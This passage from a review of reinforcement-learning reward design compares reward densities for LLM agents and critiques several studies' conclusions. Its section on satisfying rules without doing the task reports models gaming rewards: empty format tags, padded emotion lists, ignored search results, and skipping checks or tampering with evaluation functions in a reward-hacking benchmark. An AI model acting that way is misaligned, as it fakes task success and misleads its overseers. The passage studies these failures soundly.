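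Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model, then used GRPO with 1,000 new queries and eight attempts per query. They tested the agents on 1,000 other travel queries. To measure transfer, they used seven question-answering benchmarks in which the agent could search Wikipedia. All figures are percentages:

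| Model and test | Imitation only | Dense | Semi-sparse | Success only | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, travel plans | 6.9 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 3B, travel plans | 12.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| 7B, travel plans | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |
| 1.5B, question answering | 11.5 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| 3B, question answering | 30.7 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
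| 7B, question answering | 41.9 | 36.7 | 42.9 | 38.7 | 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, that the 7B model does better with a dense reward, and that rewarding success alone isn't enough. The differences are small for such firm conclusions. The success-only reward came within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best reward at the three model sizes. With 1,000 test queries, the choice of queries alone could produce a difference of up to about 4 points between two independent scores, and a new training seed could change the scores further. The smallest model also did worse with the semi-sparse reward than with either the denser or the sparser one, so performance didn't consistently rise or fall with reward density.

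The success-only reward probably did well because the models could already succeed sometimes after imitation. Before imitation, they succeeded in at most 0.1 percent of cases. Afterwards, the smallest model succeeded in 6.9 percent. If all queries were equally hard, at least one of its eight attempts would succeed for about 44 percent of queries, compared with 83 percent for the 7B model. A DoorKey agent that starts from random actions still has to find its first success.

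The choice of training queries and algorithm made a larger difference than the reward. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model only on hard queries, its success rate was 25.9 percent, compared with 49.9 percent for a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. They also changed the algorithm while keeping the semi-sparse reward fixed. ARPO, which branches into new attempts where the model is uncertain, raised the smallest model's score from 30.1 to 37.5 percent. In this experiment, better exploration helped that model more than any change of reward did. ARPO's advantage disappeared at 3B, and plain GRPO did best at 7B, where the comparison used the dense reward.

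On question answering, the 7B model trained with the dense reward scored 5.2 points lower than before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the format of the travel task. But the success-only reward also lowered the score, by 3.2 points, so the density of the reward can't be the whole explanation. Staged rewards gave the worst transfer for the 1.5B model and the best for the 3B model.

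Dense rewards may not help if a model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a language model on a graph-search problem that it couldn't solve even by luck. Methods that added dense rewards, encouraged more varied attempts or improved credit assignment all failed. Adding easier problems to the training data, without changing the algorithm, eventually led the model to solve the hard ones.

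### Satisfying the rule without doing the task

A model can also learn to satisfy a rule in a useless way. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a visual reasoning model that had to write its observations between tags. The model sometimes left the tags empty, which still counted as the correct format. When the developers added a reward for length, some responses just contained extra pairs of empty tags.

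In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), the score for recognising emotions ignored synonyms, so naming more emotions could only improve the chance of a match. The model learned to produce long lists, and the developers had to add a length penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a similar example of an agent that calls a search tool, as the rules require, but guesses the answer without using the results.

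In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) looked for such shortcuts in 13 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks let the models skip checks, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with the functions that evaluated them. R1-Zero took these shortcuts substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3, a related model. Some models that almost never took them on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. In 72 percent of the cases, the model's written reasoning included a justification for the shortcut.

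These results don't show which reward caused the behaviour. R1-Zero's training combined a format reward with a correctness reward, and a model can also learn to cheat when the correctness check is imperfect. To measure the effect of one rule, a developer would have to train the same model with and without that rule, over several seeds, and compare how often each version takes the shortcut.

### Rules written by language models

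Language models can also write the rules. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked four models for plans and turned the plans into shaping rewards for smaller agents. In DoorKey and two other small grids, the models had to list individual moves from a text description. Only two of the twelve combinations of model and grid produced a valid plan.

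They then added a program that checked each move and prompted the model for another if the move was impossible. With this checker, all four models solved an empty grid, but only GPT-3.5 solved DoorKey. The checker couldn't reject pointless moves, and some models repeated legal moves until they ran out of attempts. Complete lists of moves helped agents trained with PPO or a related algorithm, most of all in DoorKey, but incomplete lists didn't.

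Incomplete plans were more useful when they listed subgoals instead of moves, because having the key is progress wherever the agent is, while a move such as "turn left" helps only in the right position. In the Household, Mario and Minecraft tasks from the dispute over ASGRL, a plan with just one correct subgoal still helped Q-learning, although complete plans helped far more.

Checking each step sometimes made the subgoal plans worse. In Household, Claude Haiku's plans covered every subgoal without the checker but 47 percent of them with it. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that some models plan better when they write the whole plan at once. Their shaping formula for subgoals, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), leaves out γ. With γ below 1, the formula equals a true potential-based reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, so the invariance theorem doesn't strictly apply.

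Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from plans to automata by having GPT-4o write reward machines. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that write software and use the command line. The agent first writes a plan for the task. A language model then translates the plan into stages, each with conditions that must hold before and after it, much like STRIPS operators. Programs check the conditions that have a definite answer, and a language model judges the rest.

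Wang and colleagues expected agents to exploit the judge. If a condition requires repeated attempts to fix a fault, for example, an agent could run the same test several times without changing anything. They therefore limited the stage reward, so that solving the task always counts for more:

| Outcome | Stage condition met | Stage condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task not solved | −0.8 | −1.2 |

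A program also checks for suspicious actions, such as repeated commands or commands that do nothing, and caps the reward for that step at −1. The agent gets no bonus for avoiding these actions, so it can't collect reward just by behaving well.

The stage rewards apply only when none of the agent's attempts at a task succeed or at least 75 percent do. Otherwise, the agent can already learn from the mix of successes and failures. But when every attempt fails, the limit on the stage reward does little to reduce the effect of a mistaken stage condition, because the algorithm subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of −0.8 and −1.2 in equal numbers become advantages of +1 and −1. The mistake would then have its full effect, with no successful attempts to correct it.

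The larger of the two trained models, with 27 billion parameters, solved 77.3 percent of the tasks in TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line work. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 9.89 percent over the starting models across three benchmarks. That figure combines the effects of the stage rewards, planning first, and further training on similar tasks.

### Games, cars and robots

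The best-known example of a misleading reward is from a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing the race. The agent circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire and hit other boats, but still scored about 20 percent higher than human players did on average. The bicycle agent that circled its starting point exploited a similar flaw in its reward.

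The example shows that this can happen but not how often, because it covers only one agent in one game. The points were also the game's own score rather than a rule added to help the agent finish. An agent rewarded only for finishing might never have reached the line, so a proper comparison would include that agent and one with a potential based on progress along the course.

In driving, a badly chosen reward can make dangerous behaviour optimal. Suppose a car earns 1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Setting off then has a higher expected reward than staying parked whenever the chance of arriving is above 50 percent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this kind of calculation in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, an audit of reward functions from published research. They applied eight checks, including whether the shaping was safe and whether the reward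 ranked outcomes as people would, and found flaws in nearly all the rewards. The rewards they could test for risk allowed crash rates far above those of human drivers.

The audit examined which behaviour the rewards favour, not how trained cars drove. A learner might never discover the dangerous policy that its reward favours, or might drive badly for some other reason. To test whether the reward affects safety in practice, researchers would need to train the same driving agent with the original and the corrected reward, then compare the number of crashes.

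Experiments with robots suggest that designers sometimes add dense rewards too readily. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vasan, Wang and colleagues gave agents −1 on every step until they reached the goal. Before the first success, this reward gives no more guidance than a sparse one. Agents trained with it reached better policies than agents trained with dense rewards, and sometimes scored higher even when measured by the dense reward. On four kinds of real robot, agents learned from scratch from camera images within two to three hours.

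The untrained agent's rate of reaching the goal was a good early predictor of whether learning would succeed. The result therefore applies to tasks where a robot can reach the goal by chance, such as moving an arm to a nearby target, not to long sequences such as fetching a key and opening a door. It also covers only dense rewards that define the task themselves, so adding a potential to the −1 per step could still shorten the search for the first success.
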